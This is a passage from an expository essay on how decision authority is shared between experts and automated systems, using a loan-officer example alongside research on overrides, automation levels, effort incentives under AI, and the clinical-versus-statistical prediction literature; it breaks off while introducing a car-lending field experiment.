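# Who makes the final decision: expert control, autonomy and professional identity under automation

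## Discretionary decisions and how they can be shared with a machine

A discretionary decision is one that the rules leave to the judgement of the person responsible for it. A judge makes one when choosing a sentence within the legal range, and so does an engineer when deciding whether a cracked beam can stay in service. A clerk who must return any form that lacks a signature has no such discretion. Most professional work includes both discretionary decisions and ones settled by rules. Computers have long supplied experts with predictions and recommendations for the discretionary part, and they now supply drafts and finished work as well. Most experts still want the final say, but people disagree about whether they should have it and what it amounts to in practice.

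### A loan officer, a score and an applicant

Lending is a useful example because banks have written rules for how loan officers and software share the decision. Suppose a baker asks a small bank for a loan to open a second shop. The bank's software returns a credit score of 648 and recommends declining. When the baker met the loan officer, he told her that his late payments all date from a year when he was ill, and he showed her a new contract to supply a hotel. Neither fact is in the data behind the score. He also struck her as honest and hard-working, which may or may not predict whether he will repay.

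The baker is invented, but the scoring process is ordinary. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter from a US bank regulator's manual for its examiners whose text dates from March 2007, describes how scores for credit card lending are built. Modellers start with a sample of past applicants, normally at least 1,000 whose accounts went well, 1,000 whose accounts went badly and about 750 who were rejected. They look for characteristics that separate the good accounts from the bad, such as current debt or time with the present employer, and assign points to each possible answer. An applicant's score is the sum of these points. FICO scores, the best-known American kind, mostly run from 300 to 850 and rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. A score of 648 by itself gives only a ranking. To turn it into a probability of default,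 the bank has to compare past borrowers' scores with their repayment records.

A score leads to a refusal only after the bank's managers set a cut-off, the score below which the bank will not lend. They choose it by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. The recommendation to decline the baker's loan therefore depends on both a statistical estimate of his risk and the managers' choice about how much risk to accept. Some banks also leave room for discretion by having a person review applications with scores in a certain band. If this bank's band runs from 630 to 670, the baker's score falls inside it and his file goes to the officer.

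In this discretionary decision, the loan officer holds decision authority (or a decision right), the recognised right to make the final choice, whoever supplied the analysis. The scoring software is decision support, a system that informs, ranks or recommends while a person keeps decision authority. If the officer grants the baker's loan against the software's recommendation, her decision is an override, a final decision that departs from what the system recommended. Lenders distinguish two directions of override. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, defines a low-side override as accepting a risk that the system rejects, and a high-side override as rejecting a risk that the system accepts. Lending to the baker would be a low-side override. If the software had recommended approval and the officer had refused because she caught him in a lie, that would have been a high-side override.

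The direction matters for what anyone can learn afterwards. After a low-side override the bank can watch whether the borrower repays. After a high-side override there is no loan to watch. (Modellers have the same trouble with the rejected applicants in their samples, and fill the gap with assumptions about how those people would have performed.)

Bank supervisors are somewhat wary of overrides in either direction. The FDIC expects managers to track how overrides perform. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's own credit policies or objectives, and that inconsistent ones may lead to unlawful discrimination. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because an officer who follows every recommendation may be deferring to the software or may have weighed each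 case and agreed.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's examples, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects of the divisions below them. Similarly, a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

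In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior can always reverse her subordinate's proposal. But if he knows much more about the matter than she does, and their aims are not too far apart, she does better to accept it, since an alternative chosen without that knowledge may well be worse. The subordinate then has real authority but no formal authority. This can happen under ordinary conditions. A superior who oversees too many matters, or who must decide urgently, has little time to learn about each one and ends up endorsing proposals that she would have rejected had she looked into them. In the model, authority also affects how hard each side works to become informed. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to the choice between a person and an AI system.

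A credit score can take the subordinate's place. When the loan officer reads the baker's file on a quiet morning, talks to him and makes up her mind, she has both formal and real authority. When she has sixty files on her desk at the end of the quarter and accepts the recommendations in a batch, she keeps only her formal authority. Control seems to have passed to the people who built the model and set the cut-off, none of whom has met the baker, rather than to the score itself. Unlike Aghion and Tirole's subordinate, who steers the choice towards projects that suit him, a score has no interests.

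The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case of this kind in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but kept the weighting of the elements secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The partners did have formal authority over the decisions, but the German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases.

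The European court held that when a score plays a determining role in a bank's decision, producing the score is itself a "decision" under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation. That article restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The judges were worried that if only the bank's step counted as a decision, the agency would escape the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain the score to the applicant because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it. The court therefore considered what determined the outcome, not just who had the formal right to decide. However, the match between low scores and refusals does not quite settle who was in control, because bank staff who studied every file carefully and nearly always agreed with the score would produce the same pattern.

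### Five levels of automation

So far the machine has only given advice, but it can do much more before the person is no longer involved. Automation researchers have developed scales to describe the steps in between. The human-factors researchers Endsley and Kiris published one with five levels in 1995. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) adapted those levels for a survey of software developers at Microsoft, and the table follows that adaptation. On this scale, acting means producing the work or carrying out the step. A machine "decides" when its output takes effect without anyone's approval, which doesn't imply that it has a mind.

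| Level | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Decides and acts | No role |
| 2. Decision support | Decides and acts | Suggests |
| *Action boundary* | | |
| 3. Consensual | Decides and acts | Acts |
| *Decision boundary* | | |
| 4. Monitored | May veto | Decides and acts |
| 5. Full automation | No role | Decides and acts |

At level 1 the loan officer works out the baker's risk from his accounts and writes the offer or the refusal herself. Level 2 is the case described above, in which she receives the score and the recommendation and does the rest. At level 3 the software prepares the whole file, with the credit analysis, the reasons and a letter to the baker, but nothing leaves the bank until she signs. At level 4 the letter goes out by default, but she can stop or reverse it if she happens to look. At level 5 the baker applies online and gets his answer with no officer involved.

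The action boundary lies between levels 2 and 3, where the machine moves from suggesting to producing the work, subject to approval. The decision boundary lies between levels 3 and 4, where the person's approval becomes optional and the machine decides by default. (The scale gives the name "decision support" to level 2 alone, although at level 3 the person still keeps decision authority.)

Overriding the machine requires something different at each level. At level 2 the officer only has to write a different answer from the one on her screen. At level 3 she has to reject or rework a finished file. At level 4 she has to notice a problem that nobody has asked her to look for, and if she does nothing the machine's answer stands. Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, which they call contingent delegation: the agent goes ahead without prior approval, and the principal can step in afterwards,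 at a cost. The principal then intervenes only when the mistake would cost more than undoing it. Suppose that withdrawing a letter costs the bank $500 in staff time and goodwill. An officer who finds a $200 error will leave it alone, though she would have corrected it if the file had needed her signature first. A veto therefore gives her less control than a right of approval, even if she is equally well informed in both cases.

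Level 3 is the hardest to describe, and the published versions of the scale disagree about it. In the 1995 original, as summarised by Gawron (2019) in *Automation in Aviation*, the system decides and acts while the human concurs. In the adaptation by Choudhuri and colleagues, the human decides. Both versions have the person agree to what the machine has prepared, so the loan officer's signature could be her own decision or her agreement to one the software has already made. Which it is depends on what she knows and does before she signs, not on the arrangement itself.

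An organisation can also work at several levels at once. If the baker's bank sends only the scores between 630 and 670 to an officer and lets the software handle the rest, it works at level 2 inside that range and at level 5 outside it. The parts of a single decision can also be at different levels. In 2000, the automation researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed rating four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the baker's case, the first two stages are largely automatic, the officer chooses the action, and a computer may well pay out the money. Choudhuri and colleagues knew of this scheme but preferred a single scale, because one level per task made it easier to compare very different kinds of work.

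A deeper objection applies to any single scale. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticises an older ten-level version for representing only situations in which more automation means less human control. It proposes treating the two as separate dimensions, so that a design can aim for a lot of both. The five levels have the same limitation. If software computed the baker's risk and also let the officer enter the hotel contract and see how the estimate changed, it would automate more of the analysis and give her more control over the result, but the scale cannot represent that combination. It does record who has to approve what, which is enough to locate the two boundaries.

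### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Earlier tools offered suggestions while a developer worked, but an agent returns a finished product for her to approve. Experts who use agents in this way have crossed the action boundary, and they take part in the decision only at the end. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers who miss the work that builds skill may be left to "rubber-stamp" results that they no longer understand well enough to evaluate. They add that as code becomes easier to generate, people have to review and test more of it. Under either condition, Aghion and Tirole would expect those with formal authority to lose real authority. They remark that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis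 if they get involved only once it arrives. A loan officer who first hears of the baker when a complete credit file reaches her for signature is in much the same position.

### Four views and three questions of fact

Views on who should have the final say fall roughly into four groups. Defenders of expert discretion argue that the person on the spot has information the system lacks, and that authority gives her a reason to find out more. Advocates of formulas answer that a statistical rule treats like cases alike and predicts more accurately than the experts who would correct it. A third group holds that people value control for its own sake, enough to give up some expected gain to decide personally, and that this value should count. A fourth group ties the final decision to professional identity and responsibility. They argue that making it is part of being a doctor or a judge, and that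 it gives the public someone to hold accountable.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Defenders of discretion and advocates of formulas need to know whether outcomes get better or worse when experts override a recommendation. Anyone who expects machines to free professionals for more interesting work needs to know whether automating routine tasks leaves them more judgement to exercise or less. When the four camps speak of leaving the final decision to a person, they all assume an answer to a third question, whether someone who signs off on a machine's work is really deciding.

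## The case for expert discretion: private knowledge and effort

Defenders of expert discretion argue from private information (facts relevant to a case that the expert has and the system lacks) and from effort. Both arguments hold even if the formula predicts better than the expert on average and nobody enjoys being in charge.

### What the system cannot see

The standard illustration of private information comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical judgement with statistical prediction in a 1954 book. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the equation. It was built properly, but broken legs are too rare for a modeller to have collected data on them. Meehl otherwise championed formulas, and his example strongly favours the expert,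 because anyone can confirm a broken leg and nobody doubts that it would keep the professor at home.

Most private information is harder to check than a broken leg. The baker's contract with the hotel comes fairly close, because the bank can read it, and it stops being private once someone enters it in the file. The loan officer's impression that the baker is honest is what economists call soft information, which is hard to write down in a form that someone else could check. If that impression predicts repayment at all, the bank can use it only by giving the officer who met him a say in the decision.

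Experts may also know about aims that nobody gave the system. A score that predicts missed payments over the next 24 months does not predict whether the baker would remain a customer for twenty years, which the bank may care about more. But experts also have aims of their own. Athey and colleagues give the examples of a lorry driver who plans his route through a friend's town so they can have lunch, and a hiring manager who wants to discriminate by race or gender.

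Even an expert with useful facts and good intentions has to combine what she knows with the system's recommendation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who does this imperfectly. One of the errors it covers is correlation neglect, or treating overlapping evidence as independent. A loan officer makes this error if she marks the baker down for his late payments and then again for a low score that already reflects them.

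### A test for hidden expertise

Comparing an expert's accuracy with a formula's doesn't reveal whether she has private information. She may know something valuable and still be less accurate than the formula because she uses the rest of the evidence poorly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that avoids this problem.

One way to test whether a doctor uses information that an algorithm lacks is to compare pairs of patients whose recorded data are identical, where she admitted one to hospital and sent the other home. If she relied only on the recorded data, her choice within each pair was effectively random, and swapping the two decisions would be as likely to improve her record as to damage it. If swaps across many pairs nearly always damage her record, she was responding to something that mattered to the outcome and was missing from the data.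 In statistical terms, the test checks whether decisions and outcomes are still related after conditioning on all the data available to the algorithm.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine characteristics such as pulse and haemoglobin. The score was more accurate than the doctors' decisions. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, about twice the share who turned out to need it, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting only patients with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the serious cases, while the doctors caught 99%.

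Yet the doctors passed the test easily. Swapping the decisions in a pair changes the number of errors only when both the decisions and the outcomes differ, which was true of only 44 of the 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. In 42 of those 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it and discharged the one who didn't, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

The result shows that no algorithm restricted to those nine inputs could capture everything the doctors used. But it doesn't show that the missing information can't be recorded for an algorithm to use. Alur and colleagues point out that blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely and that the score ignores them. If the doctors did well because they considered blood thinners, the hospital could add a question about them to the form. The test also assumes that the expert's decision is a forecast that doesn't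 affect the outcome. That simplification is acceptable here because a different specialist usually decides on urgent treatment after admission, but many experts act in order to change the outcome.

### Advisers at Georgia State University

College advising is one such case. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to records from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and specially trained advisers decided how to respond. Students in the programme earned higher grades and more credits over four years, and their six-year graduation rate rose by 7%. Schechtman and colleagues wanted to know how much the advisers' own knowledge had contributed to these gains.

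They call an action expertly targeted if the adviser chose it because of a fact outside the algorithm's data and it helps the student because of that same fact. One adviser learned that a student had a health condition that made long walks difficult, and built a timetable with all the classrooms close together. The same timetable would have done little for most other students.

The researchers paired students with similar administrative records and swapped the advisers' actions between them. Five of the 20 types of action had a statistically significant relationship with student outcomes. Working on a degree plan was associated with high grades, and recommending a schedule was associated with returning the next term. Correcting a schedule, warning about progress towards the degree, and asking the student to book an appointment were each associated with lower grades. These five types made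 up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded actions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that 67% were "potentially expertly targeted". That figure counts every action of the five types, including any that an adviser took out of habit.

They also prove that such records alone can never establish expert targeting, because the data can be identical whether the action worked or some hidden fact led to both the action and the outcome. For example, recommending a schedule is linked to returning next term, but students often asked for the schedule, and a student who asks for next term's schedule is probably planning to come back whatever the adviser recommends. Similarly, the lower grades could mean that the advice did harm or that advisers were reaching students who were already in trouble.

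The advisers' notes mention problems such as unstable housing, a father's pressure to attend college and a refund cheque sent to the wrong bank, which makes it plausible that advisers were responding to trouble rather than causing it. But the most common reason for asking a student to book an appointment was that the student had missed one or never made one, which a booking system could also record.

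Two limitations weaken the result further. The software's risk predictions were unavailable, so the researchers could not compare its recommendations with what the advisers did. They also matched students on what the university knew at enrollment, so an adviser who reacted to last term's bad grades would seem to have private information even though those grades were in the university's database. The study provides good evidence that advisers used context, but much weaker evidence about how much of that context a better system would have missed.

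### Authority as a reason to make an effort

So far we have assumed that the expert already has her information. In practice she has to gather it, by talking to the baker or reading his contract, and she may not bother if her findings won't affect the decision. Athey and colleagues model this problem.

Suppose the bank could make the baker several loan offers. One is best for the bank and worth B to it. Another is best for the loan officer, perhaps because it involves less paperwork, and is worth b to her. The bank gets αB from the officer's favourite, and the officer gets βb from the bank's favourite. The congruence parameters α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well each side's favourite serves the other. The remaining offers would hurt both sides so badly that neither would pick an offer blindly. Refusing the loan is worth zero to everyone.

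At the start, nobody knows which offer is which. The AI identifies the offers with probability E, its capability, at no extra cost. The officer identifies them with probability e, her chosen level of effort, which lowers her payoff by g(e). The bank first decides who has authority. Then the officer chooses her effort, the side without authority reports what it has found, and the side with authority picks an offer.

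If the officer has authority, she picks her own favourite whenever she has found it. Otherwise she accepts the AI's recommendation, if there is one. The expected payoffs are:

- Bank: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- Officer: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

The officer gets b if she finds out for herself and Eβb on average if she relies on the AI. She adds effort until its marginal cost equals the difference, so (1 − Eβ)b = g′(e).

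If the AI has authority, the bank gets its favourite offer whenever the AI has found it, and the officer's findings matter only when the AI has failed:

- Bank: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- Officer: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

Her effort now satisfies (1 − E)b = g′(e). Since β is at most 1, she never makes more effort than when she has authority, and she makes less whenever β is below 1 and the AI is of any use. When the bank takes away her authority, the AI chooses exactly what the bank wants, but the officer finds out less. In both arrangements, her effort falls as the AI improves.

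### A worked example

Suppose effort e reduces the officer's payoff by e²/2, so the marginal reduction is e. Let b and B both equal 1, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. The bank then gets 90% of its maximum payoff from the officer's favourite offer, while she gets only half of hers from the bank's favourite. Her effort is 1 − 0.5E when she has authority and 1 − E when the AI has it.

At E = 0.5, the officer with authority chooses e = 0.75. The bank gets 0.75 × 0.9 from the cases she works out herself and 0.25 × 0.5 from the rest, for a total of 0.80. With the AI in charge, her effort drops to 0.5 and the bank gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.725, so the officer should decide. At E = 0.9, the bank does slightly better with the AI in charge.

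| AI capability E | Effort, officer decides | Bank's payoff | Effort, AI decides | Bank's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 0.875 | 0.56 | 0.889 | 0.13 | 0.889 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.909 |

The AI should take over at E = 0.875. This threshold is high, but it depends heavily on α. If the officer's favourite offer were worth only 0.7 to the bank, the threshold would fall to 0.25. The effort argument is therefore strongest for experts who already want roughly what their employer wants.

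(The working paper also prints a general condition for cost functions of this family, but it has the ratio of the two efforts upside down. The ratio should be (1 − Eβ)/(1 − E), raised to the power 1/γ, where γ sets how steeply effort costs rise. As printed, the condition would give the AI authority in every case, including at E = 0.5, where the payoffs plainly favour the officer.)

### Why an employer may prefer a weaker system

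In the top row of the table, the bank gets 0.90 with no AI, more than it gets with a middling AI under either arrangement. The AI has to reach about 0.89 before it is worth having, because until then the officer's lost effort hurts the bank more than the AI helps it.

This happens partly because effort is so little of a burden in this example that an officer without AI learns everything for certain. If effort were twice as burdensome, she would find the answer only half the time without help, and the bank would get 0.45. An AI with E = 0.5 would raise that to 0.65 if she kept authority and to about 0.61 if the AI took over. Authority would still switch at E = 0.875, but even a weak AI would now be better than none. So whether a better AI can hurt depends on how much effort people withdraw compared with how much they were contributing before.

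Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types, according to who should have authority and whether the employer wants the best AI available. *Replacement AI* is good enough to make the decision itself, and the employer wants it to be as good as possible. *Augmentation AI* advises a person who keeps authority and whose effort doesn't depend much on the AI's quality, so the employer also wants the best AI here. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives the example of a system that ranks loan applications without deciding on them.

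Of the other two types, *unreliable AI* has authority, but the employer lets it fail often enough to keep people alert for the cases it can't handle. *Antagonistic AI* leaves the person in charge and is deliberately biased towards options she dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid falling back on them. This can easily go wrong. In an example that Athey gave to Stanford HAI, managers prefer to hire people who look like them, and an unbiased AI spurs them to read every application so that they can argue for their favourites, which works against the employer's purpose.

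Instead of making a system worse on purpose to motivate people, an employer could pay them to take care. But the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Checking improves the result only when the AI was wrong. If the AI goes from one error in 20 cases to one in 1,000, a bonus for correct results rewards checking a fiftieth as often, so the employer has to make it 50 times as large to get the same care. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that when pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort at all grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

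Authority may not be enough to motivate an expert's effort, though it seems a cheaper incentive because her reward is a result she prefers. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who has the final say and can either accept the AI's advice or solve the problem herself. Suppose she would be right 90% of the time and the AI 85%, and that she gains 10 for a correct decision and loses 10 for a wrong one. Solving the problem herself then raises her expected payoff by 0.05 × 20 = 1. If the burden of the effort outweighs that gain, she will rationally follow advice that is worse than her own judgement.

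### What the model takes for granted

In the model by Athey and colleagues, everyone knows E, but real experts have to guess it. If the officer in the worked example believes that E is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, she cuts her effort. The bank's payoff falls from 0.80 to 0.72 if she has authority and from 0.725 to 0.545 if the AI does. The drop is larger under the AI because she then stops looking almost entirely.

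Qi and Wang (2026) model such mistakes in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. Their worker divides limited time among projects. If she judges the AI correctly, a bigger AI always improves their joint output, because the effort she saves on each project goes into extra ones. (In the model by Athey and colleagues, saved effort is lost.) If she overrates the AI, she withdraws too much effort, and over some range a bigger AI makes the output worse. If she underrates it, output still improves, but more slowly. Experience may not correct these misjudgments. Qi and Wang cite De Véricourt and Gurkan, who show that people supervising a machine can stay uncertain indefinitely about whether it is better than they are.

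In the model, the AI also detects when it has failed and then makes no recommendation. Credit-scoring software always gives a score, and would have given the baker one even if it had no useful data on bakers, so a loan officer who wants to catch its mistakes has to check the confident answers too.

Another convenient assumption is that whichever side lacks authority can prove what it has found. This fits the hotel contract but not the officer's impression of the baker's honesty. If a system with authority accepts only documented facts, the officer has no reason to gather such impressions. This connects the two arguments, because the softer the information, the more its use depends on leaving the decision with the person who has it. Verification is also a problem in the other direction, since a bank can't verify a credit agency's score if it doesn't know how the agency weighs its data.

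Effort declines smoothly in the worked example, but some later theory suggests that it may collapse instead. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker's best choice is either to do the job herself or to hand it over, so a small improvement in the AI can make her switch. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds a similar jump in one case, at the point where a person begins to trust the AI. It also finds that when the AI is unreliable, the loss of effort can outweigh what the AI adds.

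Finally, the officer in the model cares only about which offer goes out and how hard she has to work. If real experts also value making the decision themselves, they may put in more effort than the model predicts when they have authority, but they may reject good advice.

### Recruiters and the quality of their AI

The most direct evidence on effort comes from a field experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's numeracy. Some recruiters worked alone, and the others got recommendations from one of three systems, which were right 100%, about 85% and about 75% of the time. The recruiters with a system knew which one they had, practised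 with it on eight applications with feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system, clicked on less of the information and followed the recommendations more often. They were also less accurate, and the difference was statistically significant when Dell'Acqua weighted decisions by the recruiters' confidence, but weaker when he counted right and wrong answers. Recruiters with either system did better on average than those working alone, which resembles the version of the worked example in which effort is very burdensome and a weak AI still helps.

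Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker system's advantage. They were more likely to think for themselves, which helped when the AI was often wrong. With the better systems they did worse than the novices, even when the AI was perfect and they only had to agree with it.

This is good evidence that effort can fall as AI improves, and that the lost effort can cancel out the improvement, at least for freelancers doing an hour's work with a modest bonus. The experiment could not test the other half of the effort argument, that authority itself makes people try harder, because every recruiter had the final say.

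## The case for letting a formula decide

Advocates of formulas can accept that experts have information that a formula doesn't include. They argue that experts lose more by combining facts badly than they gain from knowing extra ones, so a fixed formula would produce better decisions.

The argument goes back to Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In this literature, a prediction is clinical if a person makes it in her head, and statistical or mechanical if anyone who follows the procedure gets the same answer from the same data. By 1954 researchers had compared the two methods in about 20 studies. The statistical method did at least as well in every one, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

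The earliest of these comparisons dates from 1928. The sociologist Burgess took the records of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons and tallied how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, counted for or against each of them. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the parolees' prospects. They did slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and left many cases undecided. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used only an aptitude test and school grades. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They predicted women's college grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

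### Why a simple sum can beat an expert

The main explanation is that experts are inconsistent. Suppose a bank rates applicants from 0 to 10 on repayment history and on cash flow, and the two matter equally. The formula averages the ratings, and the bank lends if the average is 6 or above. A loan officer also weights them equally on average, but in any single case she may give one of them 80% of the weight, depending on what stood out in the file or which loan last went wrong.

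| Applicant | History | Cash flow | Formula | Officer's weights (history/cash flow) | Officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6.5, lend | 20% / 80% | 5.0, refuse |
| B | 4 | 9 | 6.5, lend | 20% / 80% | 8.0, lend |
| C | 8 | 3 | 5.5, refuse | 80% / 20% | 7.0, lend |
| D | 3 | 8 | 5.5, refuse | 80% / 20% | 4.0, refuse |

The officer lends to C and refuses A, although A is better on both factors. No fixed pair of positive weights could produce that result. The formula matches her general view of what matters, and she goes wrong only in applying that view.

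An expert might have a good reason to change the weights for a particular applicant. Psychologists test for this with the lens model, which Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues use in their review, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013). The model uses correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. If the expert's average weights are right and she has no further insight, the correlation between her judgments and the outcome equals the formula's correlation multiplied by her consistency. If the formula's correlation is 0.50 and her consistency is 0.80, her judgments correlate with the outcome at 0.40. Further insight would raise that figure, but Kuncel and colleagues report that the increase is typically zero or very small.

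The emergency doctors studied by Alur and colleagues had such insight, but their decisions were still correct less often than those based on a nine-item score. Advocates of formulas would expect roughly this result, although the doctors' many needless admissions may reflect caution more than inconsistency.

Another way to isolate inconsistency is to fit a formula to an expert's own past judgements and then use it in her place. The psychologist Dawes collected several such experiments in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Formulas fitted to their predictions reached 0.50, though they used only the students' own weights.

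Even those weights mattered little. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, drew weights at random, keeping only the direction in which each measure should count, and the average random formula reached 0.51. Weighting all ten measures equally gave 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 for a regression fitted to real grades and tested on fresh cases. This is because sums of the same facts tend to rank people similarly as long as every fact counts in the right direction. For example, if two unrelated facts are on the same scale, a formula that doubles the first and a formula that doubles the second will still have a correlation of 0.80. A small bank with too few past loans to estimate good weights could therefore do quite well by adding up standardised ratings.

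Dawes also describes a 1976 study by Libby, in which 43 loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was right 80% of the time, and only nine officers beat it. Dawes chose that ratio after the results were known, which makes it look more accurate than it may be, but regressions tested on new cases were still right about 78% of the time.

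Experts are still needed to choose the facts and rate them. Dawes thought people were good at this but bad at combining the facts. He cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings had virtually no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival.

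Advocates of formulas can answer the argument from soft information by turning impressions into ratings. The loan officer can rate the baker's honesty from 1 to 5, and the formula can include that rating. A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, which Grove and Meehl describe, used a scale that combined 30 ratings, some as impressionistic as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character. By the published figures, the scale placed about 81% of 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome groups, while the psychiatric staff placed about 45% correctly. The staff also judged the outcomes, which should have helped their score.

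### Scope and size of the advantage

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the broadest review, covers 136 studies of human health and behaviour, on questions from medical diagnosis to parole violation. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Grove and Meehl tallied the results of the same 136 studies, counting a gap as decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly tied in 64. The eight studies that favored the experts had no obvious feature in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference. The experts had all the formula's data and more in most of the studies, and the formula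 never had more data than the experts.

The formula and the expert tied in almost half the studies, so the case depends partly on how one counts a tie. Grove and Meehl count ties in favor of the formula because it usually costs less. Someone who thinks experts work harder when they have authority, or who values that authority for other reasons, could count ties in favor of the expert.

Kuncel and colleagues studied only hiring and admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. A formula fitted to one group partly fits that group's quirks, so they correct its correlation in two ways. The milder correction estimates how well the best possible weights would predict, and the stricter one estimates how well the existing weights would predict for new applicants.

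| Outcome | Samples | Expert | Formula, milder correction | Formula, stricter correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's correlation with job performance is more than 50% higher than the experts', even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations and often had extra information about the applicants. For advancement and for academic results other than grades, the formula's advantage disappears under the stricter correction, but the experts do not outperform the formula in any row.

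Even a correlation of 0.44 leaves most of the variation in job performance unexplained. When Dawes reported that a formula achieved a correlation of 0.4 in graduate admissions and the committee only 0.2, a dean replied, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that the dean was assuming the rest could be predicted, even though much of a career depends on luck.

A more serious objection is that an expert can adapt when conditions change, while a formula stays the same. Kuncel and colleagues reply that nobody has documented such a case in hiring, where the main dimensions of jobs have been stable for decades. They add that a weighted sum stays mostly accurate when the ideal weights shift, unless a fact that used to count in a candidate's favour starts to count against them.

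This reply is stronger for hiring than for lending. Correlations mainly show whether a formula puts people in the right order. That is enough for an employer with five vacancies, who only needs to find the best five applicants. A bank, however, lends to everyone above a cut-off score. If a recession doubled the default rate at every score, the ranking would be as good as before, but the bank could lose money by keeping the old cut-off. Someone would have to notice and move it, but the bank's managers could make that decision without giving anyone discretion over each file.

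### A randomised experiment in car lending

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares human and machine decisions on real loans. In 2013, one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced automated underwriting, in which a machine decides whether to lend and on what terms. The lender kept its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application, with equal odds, to them or to the machine, so neither side got easier applicants. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans, according to a 2021 presentation by the same researchers.

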